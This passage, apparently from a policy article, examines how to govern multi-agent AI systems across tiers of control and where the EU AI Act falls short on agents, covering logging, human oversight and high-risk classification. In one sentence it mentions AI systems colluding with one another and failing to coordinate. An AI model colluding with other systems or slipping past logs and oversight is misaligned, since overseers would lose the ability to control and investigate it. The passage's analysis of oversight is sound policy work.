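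| Open environments | Nobody governs the whole | Verification, or none | Unknown agents on the public internet |

A company that controls every agent in a system can log all their actions and shut any of them down. In a marketplace, it controls only its own agents, so the marketplace's rules have to require joint tests, shared logs and common pauses. In an open environment, it can limit what its own agents do and treat all others as untrusted, but it cannot require others to keep logs.

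An organisation can also misjudge its tier. A shop may build and test an agent for human customers. If those customers start sending agents of their own, the shop becomes part of a multi-agent system without having decided to join one.

Reid and colleagues think much of the technology for verifying agents' identities already exists. Open environments lack a widely trusted body to issue those identities. They compare this with website security, where the free service Let's Encrypt made encryption certificates easy to obtain and became almost universal. The framework is partly a forecast, since the businesses they consulted in mid-2026 rarely built systems in which agents coordinate. It draws on laboratory studies and security demonstrations as well as real deployments, and nobody has tested whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents.

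### Gaps in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent general law on AI, was first proposed in 2021, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it suits systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility. Agents strain all three assumptions. The company that trains a model cannot foresee every tool that others will connect to it, and the company that deploys the agent may know little about the model.

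Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for use in education or the courts. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on the provider's intended purpose, which is hard to define for an agent that can do many kinds of tasks. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider genuinely excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough. An assistant that only books restaurants would probably still not count as high-risk, regardless of the combined effects of thousands of such assistants.

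The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They also find gaps in how the Act deals with privacy, human oversight and unequal access to agents. Splitting enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay a response, and regulators may lack the money and expertise to monitor agents continuously.

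The law partly covers interaction. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from dealing with people or other systems. Under a voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, developers should also consider coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems. But the code is mainly for the companies that develop these models, and many second-order situations depend on how other companies and their customers use the models.

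The Act will require automatic logs and effective human oversight for high-risk systems. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a company could technically comply with the oversight rule by sending every action to a reviewer, which would defeat the rule's purpose. In June 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, the Act will not require companies to keep the logs that investigators would need.
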